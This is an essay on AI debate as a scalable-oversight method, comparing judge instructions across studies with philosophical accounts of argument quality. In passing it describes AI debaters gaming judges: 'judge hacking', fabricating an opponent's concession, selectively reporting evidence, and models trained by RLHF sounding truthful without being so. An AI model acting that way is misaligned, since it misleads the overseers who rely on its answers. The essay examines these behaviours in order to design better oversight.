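# How AI debates should be judged: one standard of argument quality, or norms that depend on the goal

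## How AI debate works and what its judges are told to decide

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue against each other about a question, and a less capable or less informed judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Somebody who wants an answer can use the verdict as advice, or it can be used to train the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method with training in mind. Training reinforces what the winner did and discourages what the loser did. The judge's instructions matter so much because, over many debates, both systems drift towards whatever the judge favours.

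### The oversight problem

A common way to teach a language model good behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where people can't, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. In *Writeup*, a report on their experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. This encourages the physicist to be lazy, because the pay doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

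Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how a person can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others on sight even if they can't demonstrate them, such as a robot's backflip. Supervision becomes difficult when people can do neither, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw too subtle to notice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists several causes, including bias, missing expertise, and questions that take more computation than a person can do. Such tasks already exist. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) considers AI agents that carry out loosely specified work on their own, and concludes that even an expert would struggle to evaluate an agent's full output directly. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem *scalable oversight*.

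One remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the criticism may be wrong, and a person who couldn't check the answer may not be able to check the criticism either. So the two systems should take turns replying, starting with the first, until the disagreement is narrow enough for the person to settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong player's move is good, but can count the score if two strong players play on from that move to the end.

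### The debate game

In the simplest version of the game, both agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever one gains the other loses.

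Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two agents, Alice and Bob, who debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. At that point the judge would probably choose Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which seems to leave only Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins. The debate ends when an agent no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, because the judge could have felt sure before considering the passport and again before learning about the expedited service.

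The verdict then serves as a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so Bob receives 1 for the play that led to Bali and Alice receives 0 for hers. After each debate, a training algorithm adjusts the agents to make play like Bob's more likely and play like Alice's less likely. Because human time is limited, Irving and colleagues suggest that people judge only some of the debates and that a model trained on their verdicts judge the rest. After training, the system can skip the debate and give only its opening answer, which it has been trained to choose as one it could probably defend.

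The vacation debate left out nearly everything relevant to choosing between Alaska and Bali. The full case is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies to counterpoints, too large to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. The path is informative only if the debaters choose it well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes another path through the same tree, in which Alice complains that Bali is too hot, Bob answers that the judge prefers heat to cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Bali wins there too. If Alice is good at predicting which lines of argument would succeed, her loss on passports is evidence that she would also have lost on the weather. For the same reason, switching to Hawaii halfway through would concede that Bob's reply about Alaska was good enough, so Alice cannot do it.

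Debate depends on the hypothesis, as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a liar facing an equally capable opponent usually gets caught, and the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical analogy in which the judge is a simple algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power, but they treat the claim about real judges as an empirical one, and it could well fail for some of them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, as an intuition rather than a finding, that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A judge who gives up a bias once somebody exposes it could end up with better answers than unaided reasoning would give, while a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would teach the debaters to confirm it. How hard it is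 to win by lying therefore depends on the judge and the instructions the judge is given.

### Consultancy, critics and model judges

To test whether the opponent adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one, so Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*. A single expert argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the expert and then decides. The experimenters assign the expert the correct answer in half the sessions and the wrong answer in the rest. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF. The person giving feedback in RLHF also hears from one unreliable source, but a consultant assigned the wrong answer misleads the judge deliberately.

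Consultancy may look worse than it is in this comparison when the model is forced to defend an answer it would never have given. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore use "open" consultancy, in which the model works out its own answer and then argues for it. This is also closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in the same position as a consultancy judge.

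In 2018, each agent in a debate had its own answer, but in much recent work one agent proposes an answer and the other criticises it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so both can win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems, the critic gains only when the proposer loses.

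Kenton and colleagues use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human rater of RLHF with a language model and is cheaper and much faster. Their judge is a smaller model than the one they train, and they never update it, to imitate a future in which an older system supervises the training of its successor. The judge reads each exchange and votes eight times. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, before any penalties for format or length.

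### What the instructions ask for

Two judges who read the same transcript can reward different debaters if their instructions differ. Those instructions have varied a good deal, even though the procedures are all called "debate".

The sample instruction from 2018 is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." It doesn't specify how to weigh truth against usefulness, but Irving and colleagues add some guidance elsewhere. The judge should reward an agent who admits ignorance and argues successfully that it is justified, since otherwise agents will bluff on questions nobody can answer. The judge should also punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. One exposed flaw is enough to lose, whereas in contest debates judges penalise debaters for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. Irving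 and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may find the one-flaw rule unintuitive and need explicit instruction in it. If Bob makes a persuasive point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the persuasive one.

Barnes and colleagues first tried free-form debates between people and found that the dishonest side could dodge questions and steer attention away from its weak spots. Under their revised rules, each round is about a claim and an objection to it, and the debaters narrow the dispute by choosing one contested point to carry into the next round. The judge rules only on the last round, and that ruling settles the whole debate. The judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim by itself. Because this is a comparison, neither side's statements have to be entirely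 true. The rules also tell the judge to assume that exactly one of the two players is trying to be helpful and make true claims.

In Michael and colleagues' study the judge gives no verdict on the debaters at all. The judge states how probable each of two answers is, say 80% for one and 20% for the other, and may end the session or pay a small penalty to continue. The judge's score is

$$S_j = \log_2(p^*) - 0.05\,t,$$

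where $p^*$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ the number of times the judge chose to go on. A judge at 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.32 before the penalty, and a judge at 20% about −2.32. Under this rule judges do best on average by reporting what they actually believe, since overstating their confidence costs more when they turn out wrong than it earns when they turn out right. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability on that debater's own answer. Someone who argues beautifully and shifts nobody's belief gets nothing for it.

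Judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) have a similar but simpler task. They choose which of two statements is correct and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate, so the experimenters can see what the debate changed.

Kenton and colleagues give the judge the most explicit instructions. They tell the judge to ignore persuasive language and decide "*solely*" on whether the proposer's original answer is correct. How the proposer reached the answer should not matter. They also warn that the critic has been told to look for flaws even in a correct solution. However, the same prompt tells the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it cites an advanced theorem without proving it. This rule is clearly meant to guard against models citing theorems that don't exist, but it also means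 a proposer can be right and still lose. The proposer's own prompt describes both the reasoning and the final answer as critical to the decision, so the proposer and the judge are given somewhat different standards.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a formal version of debate in which the judge decides whether the transcript proves the answer, so a correct answer with a broken proof would fail.

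### Conclusion, argument and conduct

These instructions mix three things that a judge can assess: the conclusion (whether the answer is right), the argument (whether what the debater said gives good reason to believe the answer) and the debater's conduct (whether the debater quoted accurately, answered questions and avoided misleading the judge). None of the works above distinguishes all three in this way. Michael and colleagues, Carro and colleagues and (the exception aside) Kenton and colleagues ask judges about the conclusion. The formal version is about the argument. The 2018 advice to punish exposed misleading behaviour is about conduct, and the main instruction of that year could be about any of the three.

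The distinction can matter in practice, even though honest debaters with good arguments are often right. For example, one question that Barnes and colleagues used asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills exactly the space that the cube took up below the surface.

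In a hypothetical debate, Alice answers that the level stays the same because ice and water are equally dense, so the melted cube takes up as much room as the frozen one. She believes this. Bob replies that her reason is false, since ice floats because it is less dense than water. He also says that Alice has conceded that the bubble changes the result, which she never did.

Alice wins on the conclusion because her answer is correct. Bob wins on the argument because he refuted the only reason she gave. Alice wins on conduct, since she made an honest mistake while Bob invented a concession. The debater who behaves better can also have the wrong answer. If the cube contained a steel ball instead of the bubble, small enough that the cube still floated, the water level would fall when the ice melted, because the ball would sink and no longer push aside its full weight in water. With Alice's answer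 and argument unchanged, Bob would then win on the conclusion as well as the argument, but Alice would still have behaved better.

In the air bubble example, the actual instructions lead to different verdicts. Kenton and colleagues' judge should pick Alice, but may have to solve the problem from scratch to do it. They acknowledge that once a judge has found a flaw in the reasoning, the stated answer is no longer trustworthy, and that working out the right one is much harder than spotting the flaw. A judge who asks whether the transcript proves the answer should pick Bob. A judge who states probabilities should perhaps change them very little, since refuting a bad reason for a claim is not the same as giving a reason against it. The judge from 2018 has to choose between Alice's true answer and Bob's true remark about density, unless Alice exposes the invented concession, which should then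 count against Bob.

A verdict for Alice is the right advice for someone who only wants to know about the water level. It is less clearly right as a training reward, because the reward is a single number for everything Alice wrote and so strengthens her false claim about density along with her correct answer. A verdict for Bob has the same problem, because it rewards a sound objection and a fabrication together. Should one standard serve every debate, or should the standard depend on the debate's purpose?

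## The case for one standard: good arguments give good reasons to believe

Some philosophers think one standard serves every purpose. People argue to win elections, settle quarrels and show off, but on this view an argument is good only to the extent that its premises give good reason to believe its conclusion. Defenders call this the epistemic approach because the standard is what an argument contributes to knowledge and justified belief.

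### What arguments are for

Biro and Siegel (2006), in *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation*, distinguish arguments from arguing. An argument is a conclusion and the premises that are supposed to support it. Arguing is what people do with arguments, whether to persuade, confuse or even bore someone. An argument's one built-in goal is to provide reasons for belief, and Biro and Siegel think the other serious uses of arguments depend on this goal. Someone who tries to persuade you offers you reasons to adopt a belief, and two people who try to settle a dispute look for reasons to agree on one belief over another. A threat can also end a dispute, but then the quality of anyone's argument plays no part.

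Believing something means believing it is true, so a reason to believe a conclusion is a reason to think it true. A good argument can still have a false conclusion, because a premise that everyone had good reason to believe may turn out to be wrong. Biro and Siegel therefore require arguments to aim at truth but don't require good ones to reach it.

Biro and Siegel also hold that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on what the arguer or the audience believes. They test this with an example from the philosopher David Sanford about begging the question, the fallacy of relying on a conclusion to support one of its own premises. Someone argues that every member of a club attended the University of Texas and Twardowski is a member, so Twardowski attended the University of Texas. The arguer knows the first premise only from having asked every member, including Twardowski, but could easily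 have looked up a club bylaw that admits only people who attended the university. Sanford says that this arguer begs the question. Biro and Siegel reply that the argument doesn't, even if the arguer does, because anyone can learn the first premise from the bylaw without knowing anything about Twardowski. Without the bylaw or another independent source, the argument would beg the question. On their view, whether an argument begs the question depends on the evidence available in the situation, even if nobody there has used it.

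Goldman (2003), in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, describes a good argument as one that can transmit justification. Someone who has good reason to believe the premises can gain good reason to believe the conclusion by following the argument. He adds that other beliefs can block this. If I have just flipped the switch for the garage light, I have good reason to infer that the light is on, unless I also believe the socket has no bulb.

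In earlier work, especially his 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World*, Goldman assessed argument by whether it leads people to true beliefs. He considers the two versions closely related. Justified beliefs are formed in ways that make them more likely to be true, so a practice of arguing that is well suited to producing justified beliefs is also well suited to producing true ones. But this claim is about practices, and a single argument can meet one version of the standard and fail the other. In the ice cube debate, Alice gave a bad reason for a true conclusion. A listener who believed her would have gained a true belief but no justification for it.

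### An example argument

Suppose Alice and Bob now disagree about whether a patch has fixed a bug in a program. Alice argues that it did, because the program used to crash at random on one run in five and has completed ten runs since the patch without crashing.

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Alice's argument isn't valid, because a program that still had the fault could complete ten runs by luck. She could make it valid by adding the premise that no faulty program completes ten runs in a row. But that premise is false, since with the fault, this program would complete ten in a row about one time in nine. So an argument can be valid without giving a good reason to believe its conclusion.

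A premise is *acceptable* if there is good reason to believe it. A log of the ten runs would make Alice's second premise acceptable, while her word alone might not. A premise is *relevant* if its truth would make the conclusion more or less likely. The ten runs are relevant, but the company's promise to give customers a working program by Friday is not. Premises are *sufficient* if together they support the conclusion strongly enough to justify believing it. The support needed seems to depend on what someone will do with the answer. Ten clean runs might be enough for a programmer who wants to move on to the next fault, but they shouldn't be enough for a hospital about to install the program.

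Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, gives a longer list of epistemic criteria, including considering the total evidence and not just the evidence in one's favour. If Alice made a hundred runs and reported only a clean stretch of ten, her argument would be poor even if everything she said were true.

### Persuasion, agreement and winning

Biro and Siegel argue that persuading people isn't what makes an argument good, because people often succeed with bad arguments and fail with good ones. It makes sense to say "He persuaded them with a bad argument", but this would be a contradiction if persuasion made an argument good. For example, Alice might convince a judge that the patch worked by describing how brilliant its author is, and she might fail to convince a stubborn judge by citing a thousand clean runs.

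Someone who judges arguments by whether they persuade could count only the failures that are the argument's own fault. An argument isn't at fault, for example, if it fails to convince someone who couldn't hear it over the noise in the room. Biro and Siegel think that any attempt to say which failures are the argument's fault ends in an epistemic account, because those failures turn out to be failures to give good reasons. They also point out that people should use only good arguments but usually have to choose their arguments before they know what the audience believes. People couldn't follow that advice if the audience's beliefs determined which arguments were good.

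Agreement doesn't guarantee good reasons for belief either. Suppose Alice and Bob both assume, without evidence, that the fault can only show itself on a Monday. They might politely and carefully agree that one Monday without the fault proves the patch worked, but neither would have a good reason to think so. Siegel raises this objection to pragma-dialectics, a theory that judges argumentation by rules for resolving disagreements. He argues that people can follow the rules while sharing unjustified beliefs.

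Winning is even less closely tied to justification, because it also depends on the opponent. Alice could win with her ten selected runs if Bob never asked about the other ninety.

These cases show that none of the three is the same as justification. They don't show that persuasion or agreement is a bad goal, and Siegel doesn't claim they do.

### Measuring how strong an argument is

Most arguments in a debate will be like Alice's, with premises that support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. One way to measure that support is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the conclusion were true with how probable it would be if the conclusion were false. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect on a person's belief:

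$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}$$

Here $H$ is the conclusion that the patch worked and $E$ is the ten clean runs. The last fraction is the *prior odds*, or how likely the judge thought the conclusion was, relative to its denial, before hearing the evidence. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio.

If the patch worked, ten clean runs were certain. If it did nothing, each run had a 0.8 chance of being clean, so the chance of ten in a row was $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.107. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.107, or about 9.3. A judge who initially gave the patch a 30% chance of having worked had prior odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 9.3 gives odds of about 4 to 1, so the judge should now be 80% confident. A more sceptical judge who started at 5% should end at about 33%. The first judge now believes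 the patch probably worked and the second still doubts it, but the argument is equally strong in both cases.

An argument with a ratio of 1 gives no support, however convincing it feels. Siegel mentions a gambler who bets on black because red has come up ten times in a row. On a fair wheel, ten reds are just as likely to come before another red as before a black, so they give no reason to bet either way.

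Pinto (2013), in *Truth and the virtue of arguments*, warns against calling the conclusion of an argument like Alice's "probable", because that can sound like a property of the conclusion alone when it is a relation between the conclusion and certain premises. The likelihood ratio helps avoid this confusion, since 9.3 measures the support that the ten runs provide, while the 80% also reflects the judge's starting probability. Pinto is open to the Bayesian method for evaluating arguments that Hahn and Oaksford were developing, but he doesn't think its value has been shown yet. He also quotes a passage in which Biro and Siegel treat the probability calculus as one of several sources of principles. Judging the reasons for a medical diagnosis, for example, also requires some knowledge of physiology.

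The ratio also depends on what "the patch didn't work" means. If the likely alternative is that the patch halved the crash rate, ten clean runs had a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and the ratio falls to 2.9. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about the strength of the same argument because they know different things about how patches fail. *Limits of truth* (2005) argues that evaluating any argument depends in this way on the evaluator's situation and background knowledge. A defender of the objective view can reply that some background assumptions are better supported than others. That seems right, but it doesn't help a judge who lacks the supporting evidence.

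### Other ways for an argument to be good

In his 2023 paper, Siegel accepts that people can legitimately assess arguments by other standards, such as their persuasive force, their elegance, their contribution to resolving a dispute, or how satisfying the participants found them. In one of his examples, supporters of a child tax credit persuade enough reluctant Republicans to pass it. Opponents of the credit may regret this, but they would still have to rate the arguments highly for persuasive effect.

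Siegel nevertheless gives epistemic norms *conceptual priority*. To argue is to make a case for a claim, so without a case there is no argument to call persuasive or elegant. He concludes that the strength of the case is the most fundamental thing to assess. He doesn't claim historical priority, and is willing to grant that arguments may have grown out of the social practice of arguing.

It isn't obvious that this proves as much as he wants. An argument may have to make a case before it can do anything else, but someone may still have good grounds to care more about something else. Similarly, a cake has to be food before it can be a beautiful cake, but the judges of a cake-decorating contest needn't put nutrition first. Lumer (2023) defends the epistemic approach in *Justifying the epistemological theory of argumentation*, but raises a related objection. He thinks the approach's primacy can't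 rest on the meaning of words and has to rest on what good arguments are useful for.

A justification like Lumer's is easy to find for AI debate. The person supervising the AI wants to know whether its answer is right, and good reasons help with that, while eloquence doesn't. But this justification depends on that purpose, so it supports a single standard only for debates that share it.

### What an AI debate judge would do

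None of these philosophers discusses AI debates, but their view suggests a way to judge them. The judge should first estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, then ask of each argument whether its premises are acceptable and how much they support the conclusion. The judge should ignore how confident or fluent the debaters are and who seems to be winning.

In the patch debate, suppose the judge began at 30% and moved to 80% after hearing about the ten runs. Bob now shows that Alice picked them from a hundred runs and hasn't revealed the rest. Even if the fault were still present, a hundred runs would include a clean stretch of ten more than 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 9.3 to just under 1.1, and the judge should go back to about 31%. Alice's silence about the other ninety runs might well push the estimate lower. If she doesn't answer Bob, that should count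 against her, because his point removes nearly all the support she had offered. If he also complains that the patch has a silly name, she can ignore that complaint. On Goldman's account too, speakers should answer objections that would otherwise stop their listeners from having a justified belief, but they have no duty to answer feeble ones.

An epistemic standard is useful for oversight mainly because it separates an argument's merit from its effect on the judge. If a good argument were just one that moved the judge, no verdict could be mistaken, and there would be nothing wrong with *judge hacking*, which means winning verdicts through the judge's systematic errors rather than better answers.

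The standard also stays the same when the audience changes. Different things may persuade a layperson, a specialist and a small language model, but all three can try to estimate how strongly the ten runs support Alice's conclusion. If their estimates differ, one of them has made a mistake or is relying on a different background assumption, and the developers can look for it. Under a persuasiveness standard, the difference would only show that some judges are harder to persuade than others.

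Judges can't apply this standard perfectly, though. Goldman points out that a speaker may have excellent reasons for a premise and still fail to pass them on, because the listener has grounds to doubt the speaker's honesty or competence. This is a constant problem in AI debate, because Goldman's norms require speakers to assert only premises they justifiably believe, and a debater that has to defend a wrong answer is unlikely to comply. So the judge shouldn't take Alice's word for the ten clean runs, and should want to see the log or hear Bob admit that it is genuine.

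A good argument can therefore fail to give a particular judge a good reason to believe its conclusion. According to Pinto, Lumer distinguishes an argument's validity, in a broad sense that doesn't depend on any person, from its suitability for a given listener, who must already have good reason to accept its premises and be able to follow it. A sound proof that is too hard for the judge is valid but unsuitable for that judge. A weak judge who is asked whether an argument is valid may end up guessing. It is more realistic to ask whether the argument is suitable for that judge, but then the verdict depends on the audience, and the debaters have to fit their arguments to it.

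Huss (2005) makes a more practical complaint, that the epistemic approach gives people less advice they can use while arguing than a consensus-based approach does. Similarly, telling a judge to reward good reasons doesn't make the judge better at recognising them. I don't think this counts against the standard as a definition of a correct verdict, but adopting the standard leaves most of the work of designing a judge undone.

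### The character of the arguer

An epistemic standard for arguments leaves out the debater's conduct, but some philosophers think an arguer's character should count. Virtue theories of argumentation assess arguing by traits such as open-mindedness, humility and a willingness to listen. Siegel welcomes this as a way to assess how people argue, but Andrew Aberdein, a virtue theorist, also uses it to judge the arguments themselves. Aberdein grants that virtuous people can give bad arguments, but says they aren't arguing virtuously when they do. He also holds that a vicious person can give a good argument only by arguing as a virtuous person would.

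Siegel replies that even if good arguments and virtuous arguing always went together, the virtue wouldn't make the arguments good. Premises support a conclusion to the same degree no matter who puts them forward, or whether anyone does. An open-minded, humble person can also reason badly. Conversely, Bob's objection in the ice cube debate was correct even though he also invented a concession.

On an epistemic standard, Bob's conduct can also count as evidence about premises that the judge can't check. Siegel accepts that facts about an arguer are sometimes relevant to an argument, and a judge who has caught Bob inventing a concession has good reason to doubt anything else that rests on his word alone. But the misconduct gives the judge no reason to mark down an objection that anyone can verify. A developer might want to penalise Bob anyway, so that training doesn't teach him to fabricate,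 but that reason comes from the purpose of the training, not the quality of his argument.

McKeon (2024), in *On the Virtue-theoretic Approach to Argument Appraisal*, thinks that Siegel's kind of reply doesn't refute the virtue theorists. "Good argument" provides no criteria until someone specifies how the argument is supposed to be good. The critics mean that the premises support the conclusion well, while the virtue theorists mean that the argument came from arguing virtuously. Showing that these are different doesn't show that the second is illegitimate. McKeon adds that the right specification depends at least partly on what someone is using the argument for. Biro and Siegel can answer that every serious use relies on giving reasons for belief. If they are right, justification is relevant to every debate, but a judge could still have grounds to reward other things.

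## The case for norms that depend on the goal of the exchange

Many argumentation theorists think that what counts as a good argument depends on why people are arguing. A defence lawyer can properly leave out the evidence against a client, but a scientist who leaves out the evidence against a hypothesis is doing the job badly. On this view the norms of argument are *goal-relative*, meaning that the purpose of an exchange determines which norms apply to the arguments in it.

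### Walton's types of dialogue

The philosopher Douglas Walton developed the best-known version of this view. In 1995, he and Erik Krabbe sorted argumentative conversations into six types. Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* lists these six and a later addition, discovery.

| Type | Starting point | What each participant wants | Goal of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
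| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | To persuade the other party | To resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | To find and verify evidence | To prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Discovery | Facts that need explaining | To find and defend a suitable hypothesis | To choose the best hypothesis for testing |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | To get what they most want | To reach a settlement both can live with |
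| Information-seeking | A need for information | To get or give information | To exchange information |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | To coordinate goals and actions | To decide on the best available course of action |
| Quarrel | A personal conflict | To hit out at the opponent | To reveal the deeper basis of the conflict |

The participants' aims can differ from the goal of the dialogue. In a persuasion dialogue about the patch, Alice and Bob each want to win, but the goal of the dialogue is to clarify whether the patch worked. Walton judges arguments by this shared goal. An argument is good, in this practical sense, if it helps the dialogue reach the goal, and a fallacy is a move that hinders it.

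Different goals lead to different norms. To win a persuasion dialogue, Alice has to prove her claim from premises Bob already accepts or she can get him to accept. If she does so with a valid argument, Bob has to accept the claim unless he has further arguments against it. Each side presents only information that helps its own case. In an example Walton adapts from Henry Prakken, Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one, but objects that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technology. Under the norms of persuasion, Paul had no duty to bring up the newspaper reports himself.

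In an inquiry, the participants work together to prove a statement true or false or, if they can do neither, to show that the evidence is insufficient. In the strictest form, they rely only on premises they can firmly accept, so that nobody has to reopen the question later. Once they accept a statement, it stays accepted until the inquiry closes. Walton calls this property *cumulativeness* and says that less strict inquiries, with more uncertainty and conflict, lack it.

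Deliberation is cooperative too, but it ends in a decision about what to do. Participants have to share their preferences as well as their information, and the best proposal for the group may not be best for any one member. In a negotiation, people pursue their own interests, and nobody expects them to reveal how little they would settle for.

A conversation can also change type partway through. Two people deliberating about how to hang a picture decide they need a hammer and a nail, then negotiate over who fetches which. The negotiation helps them hang the picture. But when talks between a union and its employer turn into a quarrel, the quarrel may prevent a settlement. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains several traditional fallacies as shifts of this kind, including the *ad hominem*, or attack on the person. A remark about Bob's character that is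 normal in a quarrel could therefore be fallacious in an inquiry.

### Pragma-dialectics

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst built their theory, pragma-dialectics, around the single goal of resolving a difference of opinion. They compare real arguments with an ideal exchange, called a *critical discussion*, in which people pursue that goal. Mohammed (2013), in *Rationality of argumentation aimed at multiple goals*, emphasises that they mean a resolution reached by testing the opinions critically, not just any consensus.

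A critical discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, Alice and Bob establish that they disagree about the patch. In the opening stage, they agree on rules and starting points, such as the reliability of the test log. In the argumentation stage, Alice defends her claim against Bob's doubts. In the concluding stage, they decide whether her defence succeeded.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give ten rules for such a discussion and justify them by its aim. Neither party may stop the other from expressing a view or a doubt, because a disagreement that nobody can voice will never be resolved. Someone who makes a claim has to defend it on request, and a critic has to attack the claim the other person actually made. Neither party may pretend that the other has accepted a premise. At the end, Alice has to withdraw a claim she failed to defend, and Bob has to give up his doubts about a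 claim she defended conclusively.

Breaking any of these rules is a fallacy. In the ice cube debate, Bob broke one when he claimed that Alice had made a concession she hadn't made. Siegel could treat that as a fault in Bob that didn't weaken his objection about density. A pragma-dialectician would treat it as a fault in the argumentation itself, because Alice and Bob can't resolve their disagreement if one of them misreports what the other accepts.

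The rules still let people try to win. Alice can choose the points that best support her case and present them in a way that suits her audience, which later pragma-dialecticians call *strategic manoeuvring*. She goes wrong only if her tactics break a rule.

### Leaving out evidence

In the previous section, Alice ran the patched program a hundred times and reported only ten clean runs in a row. On Walton's view, whether she did anything wrong depends on the type of dialogue she was in.

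In a persuasion dialogue, she has done nothing wrong so far. Bob's job is to find the weaknesses in her case, and if he challenges her to show that the ten runs are representative, she has to give an argument or lose the point. *One-sided arguments* (van Laar, 2005) gives two reasons to tolerate one-sidedness: nobody can answer every possible objection in advance, and people often expect an arguer to represent one side. The paper defines an argument as one-sided if the opponent could still challenge a premise or the step from premise to conclusion, or has made such a challenge and not yet had an answer. Almost every opening argument is one-sided by that definition, so one-sidedness can't be a fault in itself.

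But his model also has two basic rules. Each party must try to win, which brings out the considerations on both sides, and must leave the other enough room to do the same. Not mentioning the log didn't break the second rule, but refusing to let Bob see it plausibly would.

Now suppose Alice and Bob are conducting an inquiry into whether the patch worked. Alice should report all hundred runs without waiting for Bob to ask. If they conclude from ten selected runs that the patch worked, the mistake will carry over into everything they infer from that conclusion. They will also miss the possibility that the correct finding is "insufficient evidence".

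In a deliberation about whether to install the patch at a hospital tomorrow, Alice should again disclose the other ninety runs. She should also say how long it would take to restore the old version, and that she would like to finish before her holiday. These two facts have no bearing on whether the patch works, so an inquiry could ignore them. But the group deliberating may not need to settle whether it works. If they could restore the old version within seconds and without risk, installing a patch with a 31% chance of working might be reasonable.

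Van Laar gives a real case of omitted evidence. In 2002 US Vice President Dick Cheney presented the seizure of thousands of metal tubes as irrefutable evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear scientists had doubts because the tubes were too narrow, too thick, too shiny and too long compared with actual centrifuge parts, and seemed suitable for rockets. *The New York Times* later found that senior officials had repeatedly failed to disclose these doubts fully. In Walton's terms, the officials were trying to persuade but presented their case as the outcome of an inquiry. That is worse than open advocacy, because people who think an inquiry has taken place have less reason to ask what is missing.

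Defenders of a single epistemic standard can accept most of this. They can say that the ten selected runs support Alice's conclusion equally weakly in all three dialogues, and that only her duty to mention the other ninety changes. They seem right that the support is the same, so the example shows only that norms of disclosure depend on the goal.

### McKeon on standards of rationality

McKeon (2024), in *A Case for Different Standards of Argumentative Rationality*, argues that whether an argument makes it rational to believe its conclusion can depend on the aim of giving it. He assumes that an argument makes belief in its conclusion rational if and only if it has the features that make arguments good. The epistemic approach requires the premises to justify the conclusion, while pragma-dialectics, as McKeon simplifies it, requires both parties to accept the premises and correctly judge that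 the conclusion follows. The two approaches therefore disagree about when an argument makes belief in its conclusion rational.

McKeon discusses a test case from Siegel and Biro in which two people agree that nobody of a certain race should hold public office. One of them points out that a candidate is of that race, and they conclude that the candidate should not be elected. The argument meets the pragma-dialectical conditions, but the shared premise is unjustifiable, so Siegel and Biro think the theory must be wrong.

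McKeon replies that this objection begs the question. It shows only that the belief isn't rational in the epistemic sense, and pragma-dialecticians never said it was. He thinks the pragma-dialectical standard applies when the arguer aims at rational persuasion, and the epistemic standard applies when the arguer aims at knowledge or justified belief. There is no good reason to choose one as the only genuine standard, because each theory of good argument starts from a particular purpose that arguments can serve.

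McKeon may be right that the objection doesn't refute pragma-dialectics on its own terms. But the example gives people a reason to care more about one standard than the other. Someone deciding whom to vote for gets no help from learning that a conclusion follows from a prejudice both speakers share. McKeon ends with doubts about his argument, and wonders whether there might be a single, less demanding standard, on which believing a conclusion is rational if the premises are reasons for it at all, good or bad. People could then ask separately whether those reasons justify the belief or fit what the parties had agreed. That would restore a common standard, but it would be too weak for a judge to use in deciding which of two debaters had the better case.

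### Arguments with several goals

A single argument can also serve several goals at once. Mohammed's main example is a politician in a parliamentary debate, who may want to criticise the government, promote their party's plan and look after constituents. She proposes that analysts treat such a speech as a contribution to several simultaneous discussions and assess it separately in each.

Suppose an opposition politician says that a hospital's new software has crashed twelve times since the health minister approved it. This may be a strong argument for replacing the software. It is weaker as an argument that the minister was negligent, because the minister might have followed good advice. An average of the two assessments would not be useful for either question.

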